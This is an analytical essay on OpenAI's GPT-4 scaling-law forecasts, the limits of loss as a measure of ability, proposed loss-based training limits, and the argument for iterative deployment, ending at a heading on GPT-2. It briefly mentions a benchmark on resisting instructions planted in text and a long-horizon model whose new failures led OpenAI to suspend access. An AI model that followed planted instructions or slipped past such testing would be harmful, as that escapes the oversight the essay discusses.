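# OpenAI's claims of predictable scaling and its case for gradual impact through iterative deployment

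## How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller models

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained to predict text, that the American company OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company forecast parts of the model's performance from much smaller models. A few weeks before the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in the essay "Planning for AGI and beyond" that releasing successively stronger models would make the transition to AGI gradual. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the essay describes as AI "generally smarter than humans".

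OpenAI's claim that scaling is predictable is separate from its case for gradual impact, because a development can be predictable without being gradual. It is predictable if someone can forecast it accurately, however large the change, and gradual if it arrives in small steps, whether or not anyone forecast them. Astronomers can predict a total solar eclipse to the minute centuries ahead, but the daylight still disappears suddenly. The pronunciation of a language changes gradually over generations, yet nobody can say how English will sound in 300 years. So even a perfect forecast of GPT-4 would not tell us whether its abilities, or its effects on the world, came on gradually.

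### The loss forecast

OpenAI's forecasts start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The simpler forecast was of loss, the model's average error when predicting the next piece of text (lower is better). The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The overall loss is the average of these values across every position in the test text. With base-2 logarithms, a word given a probability of 50% has a loss of one bit, and a word given 1% has a loss of about 6.6 bits. OpenAI plotted GPT-4's loss in bits per word.

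A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or some other score, to training compute. It is usually a power law: each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the loss by the same fraction. On a plot with two logarithmic axes that makes a straight line, as Weng explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026). OpenAI used a power law with one extra term:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is training compute and L is the loss at the end of training. The exponent b is negative because loss falls as compute rises, and its size determines how quickly loss falls. If we measure compute so that GPT-4's total is 1, then a is the part of GPT-4's loss that more compute could still remove. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute. Earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next, so even an ideal predictor often couldn't predict the next word with certainty.

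OpenAI did not publish its fitted values, so this example uses invented ones: a = 0.3, b = −0.1 and c = 1. A model with one ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute then has a loss of 4.0 bits per word, a model with 1/10,000 has 1.75, and GPT-4 itself has 1.3. If a forecaster leaves out c and draws a straight line through the two small models on logarithmic axes, the line puts GPT-4 at about 1.0. The forecast is too low because the line misses the curve's bend, which is slight among the small models.

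To predict GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI fitted a curve to the results of models trained with the same methodology but at most 1/10,000 of the compute. It measured loss on its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data, so GPT-4 could not do well by memorising the code. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results from the run. It reported that the final loss matched the forecast with "high accuracy", and its plot shows GPT-4 on the fitted curve, but it gave no figure for the error.

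OpenAI's reasons for predicting GPT-4's performance were mostly practical. Engineers can tune a small model by training it many times with different settings, but a run the size of GPT-4 is too expensive to repeat that way, so they need settings that carry over from small models to large ones. On its launch page for GPT-4, OpenAI described rebuilding its whole training system over two years and training GPT-3.5, the previous model, as a first "test run" that exposed some bugs. GPT-4 then became its first large model whose training performance it could predict accurately ahead of time. The forecast could also help engineers detect faults, because a loss well above the predicted curve would have given them good reason to suspect that something had broken.

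OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is good evidence that loss can be predicted from smaller models. Researchers already expected loss to follow a power law, but OpenAI committed to a number early and hit it across a 10,000-fold gap in compute, which is hard to do by luck. However, the forecast only covered scaling up OpenAI's 2022 methodology with more compute, and a curve fitted to one methodology may not hold for a different data mix or model design.

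### The coding forecast

Few people want to know a model's loss on a private codebase for its own sake. OpenAI therefore tried to predict something closer to an ability: the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that ask a model to write short functions in the language Python. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass its tests. OpenAI found that an approximate power law held here too:

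−E[log(pass rate)] = αC⁻ᵏ

The left-hand side is the average logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems (E denotes the average), with the sign flipped. It is positive and shrinks towards zero as the model improves. On the right, α and k are positive constants that come from the fit. Reversing the logarithm turns the average back into a percentage, the geometric mean of the pass rates, which serves as a "typical" pass rate for the group.

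Another invented example shows how the formula behaves. Let GPT-4's compute be 1 again, with α = 0.5, k = 0.2 and natural logarithms.

| Share of GPT-4's compute | αC⁻ᵏ | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 5.00 | 0.7% |
| 1/10,000 | 3.15 | 4.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.99 | 14% |
| 1/100 | 1.26 | 28% |
| 1/10 | 0.79 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 61% |

The middle column falls by the same 37% at every step, but the pass rate rises unevenly. The first tenfold increase in compute adds less than four percentage points, while the increase from 1/100 to 1/10 adds almost 17. If a developer had released only the models at 1/100,000 and at full compute, the public would have seen a program that almost never wrote working code replaced by one that usually did. Yet the law has no jump in it, and anyone who had the formula could have forecast the whole rise.

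OpenAI fitted its scaling law to models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, so this forecast extrapolated less far than the loss forecast. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six difficulty buckets based on the smaller models' performance. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended, using only information from before the training began. The published chart shows that the forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest bucket, which holds 23 problems. OpenAI wrote that its forecasts for the other five buckets were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

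OpenAI did not explain that miss. One possible cause is that the coding formula has no counterpart to the irreducible loss c, so the predicted pass rate approaches 100% as compute grows. If some easy problems have ambiguous instructions or faulty tests, a real model's pass rate will level off below that, and the error will show up first where pass rates are already high. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale, which averaging across problems hides.

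A more serious limitation is that the method cannot handle a problem that a small model never solves, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Very low pass rates are also hard to measure, since a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries needs tens of thousands of attempts before anyone can estimate its rate. OpenAI therefore restricted the law to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given a large number of samples. It hypothesised that the relationship holds for all the problems in HumanEval, but the forecasts could not test this on the ones it had to leave out. This limits the method's value for safety, because the abilities that people most want warning of are the ones that small models do not show at all, which leaves no data to extrapolate from.

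The forecast quantity also corresponds to the geometric mean of pass rates, whereas benchmark tables usually report the ordinary average. Suppose a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its ordinary average is 45.5%, but its geometric mean is about 9.5%. A second model that passes both problems 9.5% of the time has the same geometric mean but an ordinary average of only 9.5%. OpenAI published no forecast of GPT-4's headline HumanEval score, which was 67%, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5.

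### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI's researchers also wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", and gave a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, which drew 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11.

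Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds when the outcome suggests the opposite answer. The prompt opens with ten solved examples. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5, plays, and loses $900. The prompt asks whether he made the right decision and gives the answer no, which is correct because the bet loses about $819 on average. In all ten examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so they also fit the simpler rule "yes if the player won". The model is then asked about David, who has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, plays, and wins. A model that has picked up the simpler rule answers yes, but the correct answer is no because the bet loses $46.70 on average.

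With two possible answers, guessing scores 50%. McKenzie and colleagues found that the smallest models scored about that, and that accuracy dropped below chance at around 10²² operations of training compute. The larger models had become good enough to find a misleading pattern in the examples. Human annotators agreed with the intended answer in every case they checked.

GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI's bar chart shows it close to 100% accuracy, above four earlier models, but doesn't give exact figures. Exact figures are available for PaLM, a family of models from Google. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested four sizes of PaLM, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Accuracy was 46.7% at 1 billion parameters, 20.0% at 8 billion, 44.8% at 62 billion and 88.3% at 540 billion.

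The two smaller PaLM models scored 46.7% and 20.0%, so a forecaster who had only those results would sensibly have predicted further decline and been badly wrong. The largest PaLM used only about 70 times as much training compute as the 8-billion-parameter model, according to figures from Wei and colleagues, whereas OpenAI's coding forecast extrapolated across a factor of 1,000. A forecaster working at that distance from the largest PaLM would have had only the 1-billion-parameter model, whose score was near chance and gave no sign of the fall or the recovery.

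Wei and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call speculative and did not test directly. The prompt contains a distractor task (did the player win?) alongside the true one (was the bet worth taking?). Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, so they score below chance. Large models can ignore the distractor and do the true task. This explanation is at least consistent with another of their results, which shows that the shape of the curve depends partly on the prompt. When they added a worked example with step-by-step reasoning, the dip vanished, and accuracy rose from 54.9% in the smallest model to 97.1% in the largest.

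Of the 11 prize-winning tasks, four still showed worsening performance at PaLM's largest size, while six followed the same U-shape and one improved throughout. McKenzie and colleagues also report one task, on resisting instructions planted in a text, where performance first improved and then declined as models grew. They conclude that even the direction of a trend among small models may not hold among larger ones.

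It is unclear what drove GPT-4's own result. McKenzie and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not make clear whether the version it tested had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is a form of post-training, which follows training on next-word prediction and shapes how a model uses its abilities. If it had, the extra training may partly explain the result, though PaLM's recovery suggests that compute could have been enough.

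*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that most of the models tested on the task, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, scored close to 100%. The difficulty for forecasters remains, because a fitted curve assumes that the trend among small models will continue, and on this simple task it did not.

### What outsiders could check, and the promise of more forecasts

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason, and that safety would become an important reason for secrecy as models grew more capable. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set.

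Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the forecasts, because the charts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's and the GPT-4 Technical Report leaves out the fitted constants. OpenAI also published the forecasts and the outcomes together, so the public has only the company's word that the forecasts came first, though there is no particular reason to doubt it. These gaps hardly matter for the loss result, which is what earlier work on scaling laws would lead one to expect. The coding result was newer, and the public evidence for it is one chart of 23 problems and a sentence or two about the remaining difficulty buckets.

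OpenAI published no forecast of the abilities that drew most of the attention in 2023. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10% of test takers, and GPT-4 scored around the top 10%. Someone at OpenAI may have expected that improvement, but the GPT-4 technical report contains no prediction of it.

OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. That would have improved on the GPT-4 exercise, particularly if the company had published the predictions before the results. It does not appear to have published any for a later model, though it may well make such forecasts internally. In November 2023, according to a news log kept by Alan D. Thompson, Altman said it was technically hard to predict what new skills GPT-5 would have: "Until we go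 train that model, it's like a fun guessing game for us".

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the measured loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, under the name log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The HumanEval forecast comes closest to an exception, but it predicted pass rates from compute without using loss.

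## What a predicted loss says about a model's abilities

Loss is an average over every token in a test text. (A token is the unit a language model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word.) A particular ability may affect only a few of those tokens. Suppose one token in every thousand depends on getting some arithmetic right, and a new model raises the probability of those tokens from 10% to 90%. The new model usually gets the arithmetic right, but its loss is only about 0.002 lower (using natural logarithms). Many other small improvements would lower the loss by the same amount, so a forecaster who correctly predicts a fall of 0.002 can't tell which of them will cause it.

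One way to avoid this problem is to forecast scores on particular tests, as OpenAI did with HumanEval, but that has turned out to be harder than forecasting loss.

### From the probability of an answer to a test score

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point where predictability is lost. They tested five families of openly available models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

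Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written next. The scorer converts this logarithm to a probability, then divides it by the total probability of the listed choices to get the right answer's share. The model gets the point if that share is larger than every wrong answer's.

An invented question with four choices shows what can go wrong:

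| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| Probability of the other two wrong answers together | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Right answer's share among the four choices | 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Result | correct | wrong | correct |

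The first two rows improve steadily, and a scaling law could describe them well. But the result flips from correct to wrong and back, because the medium model has also learned that one of the wrong answers is plausible. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to know how the probability of each wrong answer will change, and the loss on the right answer doesn't contain that information. Hindsight Neglect, the betting task on which medium-sized models did worse than small ones, may be an extreme case of this.

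Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step weakens the relationship between training compute and score. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the two, where 1 means that the score rises every time compute does. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Converting the logarithm back to a probability changed nothing, because it kept the models in the same order. When the calculation also included the wrong answers, only 40% of questions were still above 0.75, and marking each answer as simply right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

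Switching from all-or-nothing marking, which can make smooth progress look like a jump, to partial credit did not restore the lost correlation. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with the Brier score, which gives credit according to how much probability the model puts on each choice. They suggest that scaling laws for the wrong answers might be possible.

Even their starting point, the loss on one specific answer to one specific question, is quite different from the loss OpenAI forecast for GPT-4, which is an average over a whole body of text.

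### Forecasting benchmark scores from compute

A paper from Apple is more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left loss out altogether and fitted benchmark scores directly to training compute:

−log(Q) = A/Cᵅ

Q is the model's accuracy on a benchmark, C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. With four choices, for example, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 0.5.

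Krajewski and colleagues' formula closely resembles OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, but it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms for separate problems. It therefore still works when a model never solves some of the problems.

They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For the main forecasting test, they fitted the formula to runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The table gives some of the results. Relative error is the error as a share of the score.

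| Benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 2.0 | 4.7% |

Both papers report results on ARC-Challenge, and the results are compatible. As models grow, their answers to individual questions can flip between right and wrong while the average score over many hundreds of questions rises smoothly, because the flips partly cancel out. So a developer can often forecast a benchmark score quite well without knowing which questions the model will get right.

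Krajewski and colleagues also compared their direct method with the more common two-stage one, which predicts loss (or a similar measure) from compute and then accuracy from loss. The direct method extrapolated better because the errors of the two stages compound. When the training recipe stays the same, predicting loss seems to be an unnecessary step in predicting ability.

The Apple forecasts extrapolate over a much smaller range of compute than OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which spanned a factor of 1,000. They also assume a fixed mix of training data and, for the errors given above, a fixed ratio of data to model size, and they require a benchmark on which small models already do better than chance. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. The method therefore cannot predict an ability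 that small models lack entirely, or one that nobody has written a test for.

### OpenAI's loss figures since GPT-3.5

Pachocki's essay "Perplexity and Intelligence" argues for watching loss anyway. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, since predictable text needs fewer bits to store. In Pachocki's view, modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training such a compressor on a very large body of data, and most other techniques make use of intelligence the model already has. According to *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), he also points out that benchmarks quickly stop being useful as models improve, while loss has stayed informative.

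The essay's main figures, which overfeed.news lists in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), are losses per token on code that OpenAI kept out of training. The losses use natural logarithms, so each one can be converted into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
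|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

A reader couldn't guess from the right-hand column what happened between the rows. Pachocki's links between loss and ability come from observing models that already existed. According to Abu-Fadel, Pachocki writes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, became productive at about GPT-4's level of loss. Below a loss of 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities emerge in cybersecurity and mathematics.

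He offers no such list for the next range. "I don't know what those capabilities will be", he writes, in a passage quoted by the forum user Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, and he adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. OpenAI can extend its curve to 0.70, but it has no examples of what models do there. Similarly, someone who had only seen a lake in summer could correctly forecast a temperature of −10 °C without knowing that the water would turn solid. The expectation that something important will appear is an extrapolation from two or three earlier cases, so it deserves much less confidence than the loss forecast for GPT-4 did.

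Two months earlier, Pachocki (2026) had acknowledged in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments and that "we are sometimes surprised by their results". He added that the results become harder to interpret as systems grow more capable, and that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. So OpenAI can finish training a model and still not know exactly what it can do.

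The timing of the loss figures was also a surprise, at least to outsiders. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's chart of 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. Loss in pretraining, the stage of next-word prediction that comes before post-training, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

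This does not refute the GPT-4 result, because OpenAI's scaling law predicted loss from compute with a fixed methodology, while the new chart plots loss against dates. Companies change both compute and methods over time. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead, which would show how much of the acceleration came from larger runs and how much from better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) plausibly suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research progress at once. If so, the recent pace might not last.

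### Equal loss, unequal ability

The biggest weakness of loss as a measure of ability is that it leaves out post-training. Laboratories measure loss on the base model, the model as it stands after pretraining, by having it predict a fixed text. The model has no chance to work anything out first, so learning to reason at length does not lower its loss.

Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with little difference in loss. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A forecaster in March 2023 who knew every future value on OpenAI's loss curve would have expected little progress in those years. According to Pachocki, the first results that convinced OpenAI it could scale up the training of reasoning models came in mid-2023, a few months after the *GPT-4 Technical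 Report*, and no scaling law fitted to base models could have accounted for them.

Models with similar pretraining loss can also differ in ability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) writes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Those scores appear to be on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch estimates that the best models' scores rise by 16.6 points a year, so if the scale is the same, the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress.

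Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that Kaplan also says large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in ability with almost no change in loss.

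Loss began falling much faster in early 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's own index shows a matching break in trend. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens, for instance in long reasoning. Progress on that skill could have raised benchmark scores while loss was nearly flat.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much ability can rise at a constant loss. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. His sample was 19 open-weight reasoning models (ones anyone can download and run) released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed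 loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%).

This partly supports both sides. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, which suggests that loss helps predict ability once the date is known. Yet about half of the yearly improvement came from something other than lower loss. The date reflects everything else that improved over time, which probably includes better post-training but could also include training aimed at the benchmarks. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

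Pachocki's best defence is that pretraining makes the later gains possible. If reasoning only became productive at GPT-4's level of loss, then reaching that level was a precondition for the later progress, even though loss barely changed during it. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies a model's knowledge and post-training gives it access to that knowledge. This seems right, but it makes loss a poor guide to when the later gains would come. GPT-4 had reached the necessary level by 2023, and its loss gave no indication of how much reinforcement learning would later improve models like it.

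### Problems with comparing losses

Even as a measure of pretraining alone, loss is difficult to compare across companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other's into 1,500, the losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look stronger than they are. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard. They appear to be right, since Ivanov's study used a version of loss that does not depend on how a model splits text.

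The choice of test text matters too. OpenAI measures loss on code, using a test set it acknowledges is small. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which could exaggerate their progress. Ivanov checked Ord's concern for open-weight models by measuring loss on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, and his main result hardly changed. A shared test set would deal with much of the problem, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could make one fairly easily.

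A harder problem is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on a given text, the constant c in OpenAI's scaling law. If this floor were 0.65 for OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than half of the loss any model could still remove. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove about an eighth. It is unclear whether ability would improve by a similar amount in both cases. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the difficulties with his own proposal. Larsen and colleagues are not very worried by it, but their reason, that they want AI development to slow down now in any case, does not help to interpret a fall in loss.

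### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to pass each one until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He does not say where the first limit should be or, as Abu-Fadel notes, who would check compliance. Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assessed a simple version in which companies stop training models with lower loss for at least a few months. They think it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. Companies could game it, because a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. Researchers would also keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, so progress could jump once it was lifted. They also find it plausible that post-training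 existing base models could already produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the cap. Ivanov estimates that, if his open-weight result applies to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

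## The argument for releasing AI in steps, premise by premise

If nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, one alternative is to release it and find out. Much of "Planning for AGI and beyond", the essay by Altman that OpenAI published in February 2023, reasons this way. Altman writes that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far, which makes "planning in a vacuum very difficult". He wants OpenAI to release successively stronger models and learn from their use, a policy the company calls iterative deployment. He doesn't set the argument out formally, but it depends on five premises:

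1. A gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one.
2. Releasing each stronger model makes the transition gradual.
3. Real use teaches things that laboratory tests cannot, and the lessons carry over to the next model.
4. The stakes are fairly low while society learns.
5. OpenAI will change course if the balance of benefit and harm shifts.

### Why gradual is better than sudden

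Altman prefers a gradual transition mainly because it gives people time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post by two outsiders who tried to state OpenAI's case as strongly as they could, adds a technical reason. Researchers may need each generation of models to help make the next one safe, and that is more likely to work if the next one is only a little stronger.

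None of the critics discussed below disputes that gradual change is better. But most of the benefits come from having more time, which small steps don't guarantee. If a developer makes each step a third as large but releases three times as often, society has no more time to adapt than before.

Even in the original essay, Altman treats releasing models in steps as only part of what is needed. He concedes that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and he expects even a transition that starts slowly to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". He therefore thinks that coordination among developers to slow down at critical points will probably be important, if only to give society time to adapt. He also suggests that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase training compute.

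Altman sounds more relaxed in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He writes that the takeoff has already started, and that using AI to speed up AI research is "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI does the research that produces stronger AI. He still expects the singularity, the period when AI far surpasses human abilities, to arrive "bit by bit", because people soon take each new wonder for granted. He describes technological progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical when people look ahead and flat when they look back.

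A smooth curve can still be too steep for people to keep up with. A quantity that doubles every year grows 512 times as much in the tenth year as in the first, without any sudden jump. Altman's evidence that people will adapt is mostly that they have adapted before, as when jobs changed after the industrial revolution. But that change took generations, and he himself writes that the pace would be quite different if AI could do a decade's research in a month.

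The time gained from a gradual transition also helps only if someone uses it. Altman listed time for regulation among the benefits of such a transition. Three and a half years later, in September 2026, OpenAI argued for a federal framework in the United States and wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

The 2023 essay goes straight from the benefits of a gradual transition to the policy of release, with almost no separate argument that releasing models makes the transition gradual. The forum post does argue for this step, saying that if a developer holds a model back, someone else may release a similar one later, and the public then experiences a bigger jump.

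### Unused computing power

In a footnote to his essay, Altman writes that AGI could arrive soon or far in the future, and that the takeoff from the first AGI to much stronger successors could be fast or slow. He says many people at OpenAI think the safest combination is an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff, partly because an early AGI would leave "less of a compute overhang".

A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that developers could use to scale up AI quickly but have not yet used. If the first AGI needs half of all the chips its developer can get, the developer can at most double its compute before it has to wait for factories to make more chips. If everyone instead stopped AI research for ten years while chips kept improving, the same AGI might need only a thousandth of the available computing power, and the developer could scale it up a thousandfold almost immediately.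 According to this argument, using computing power as it becomes available makes AGI arrive sooner but makes the takeoff slower.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more valuable time is during a takeoff than before one. A commenter on the forum post guessed that a pause would gain six months at the current level of AI and lose three months at a more advanced level. With those numbers, a pause does more harm than good if a month during the takeoff is worth more than two months now. That is quite plausible, since researchers could then study very powerful systems directly. Another commenter estimated that, for alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend), time during the takeoff is ten times as valuable.

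OpenAI's efforts to expand the supply of computing power are hard to reconcile with the footnote. In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, published in Obsolete the next day, pointed out that more chips would increase the overhang he had said worried him. It added that even 1% of that sum would nearly double spending on chipmaking equipment.

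OpenAI has kept expanding its computing capacity. The Decoder reports that Altman's 2026 statement of principles defends the company's massive compute purchases by saying that AI infrastructure has to become much cheaper. In August 2026, Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* presented the first measured results from Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed for running models. Making AI cheaper may be a good reason to build more capacity, but it doesn't answer the objection about overhang.

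The objection seems mostly right. The best defence is probably that chips only add to an overhang if they are free for a sudden expansion, and OpenAI is already using its chips. But much of that use is answering customers' requests, and if a model became good enough to do AI research, a company could switch those chips to running thousands of copies of it.

Another commenter on the forum post raised a simpler problem with the footnote: a company can't just choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. A developer that hurries will probably get AGI sooner, but it can only hope that the takeoff will be slow.

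### Whether the lessons carry over

In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* recast the argument as a choice between two views of AI progress. In a "discontinuous world", AGI arrives at a single moment, when AI systems go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers can only practise for that moment, so they treat today's weak systems with much more caution than they seem to need. In a "continuous world", the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI wrote that it used to hold the discontinuous view and now holds the continuous one, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

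On this account, lessons from one model should apply to the next because successive models are similar enough, a point the 2023 essay mostly took for granted. But OpenAI adds that what it learns from one generation of models, or one way of training them, is "useful but not definitive" for later generations and new training paradigms. The company was adopting a new paradigm, reasoning models, when it wrote this.

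Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a related objection in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little between releases. He also said some of OpenAI's new systems could differ significantly from anything it had released before, and he was not convinced by its argument that the differences would be small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, named GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research (an OpenAI research tool) as plausible examples of discontinuous progress. He supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but worries that safety measures that worked on one model can stop working on the next.

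OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but it concedes part of Trager's point in its own caveat. How much that point matters depends on the lesson. A filter that blocks a common scam will probably still be useful a year later, but good behavior from a model that can only write short answers is weak evidence of how a successor will behave when it works alone for days.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later case of this kind. When some of the company's staff used a model trained for long-running tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used what it had learned to build new tests. This supports the claim that developers can learn things from real use that they cannot learn from laboratory tests. It also shows that the lessons from earlier models, which had shaped the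 original tests, were not enough for the new one.

OpenAI learned all this without releasing the model to the public. Some lessons require a public release, such as how criminals will try to misuse a model or how employers will respond to it. But proponents of iterative deployment tend to treat all learning from use as a reason for release, even though a developer can learn much of this from a small group of users.

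### The dispute over GPT-2

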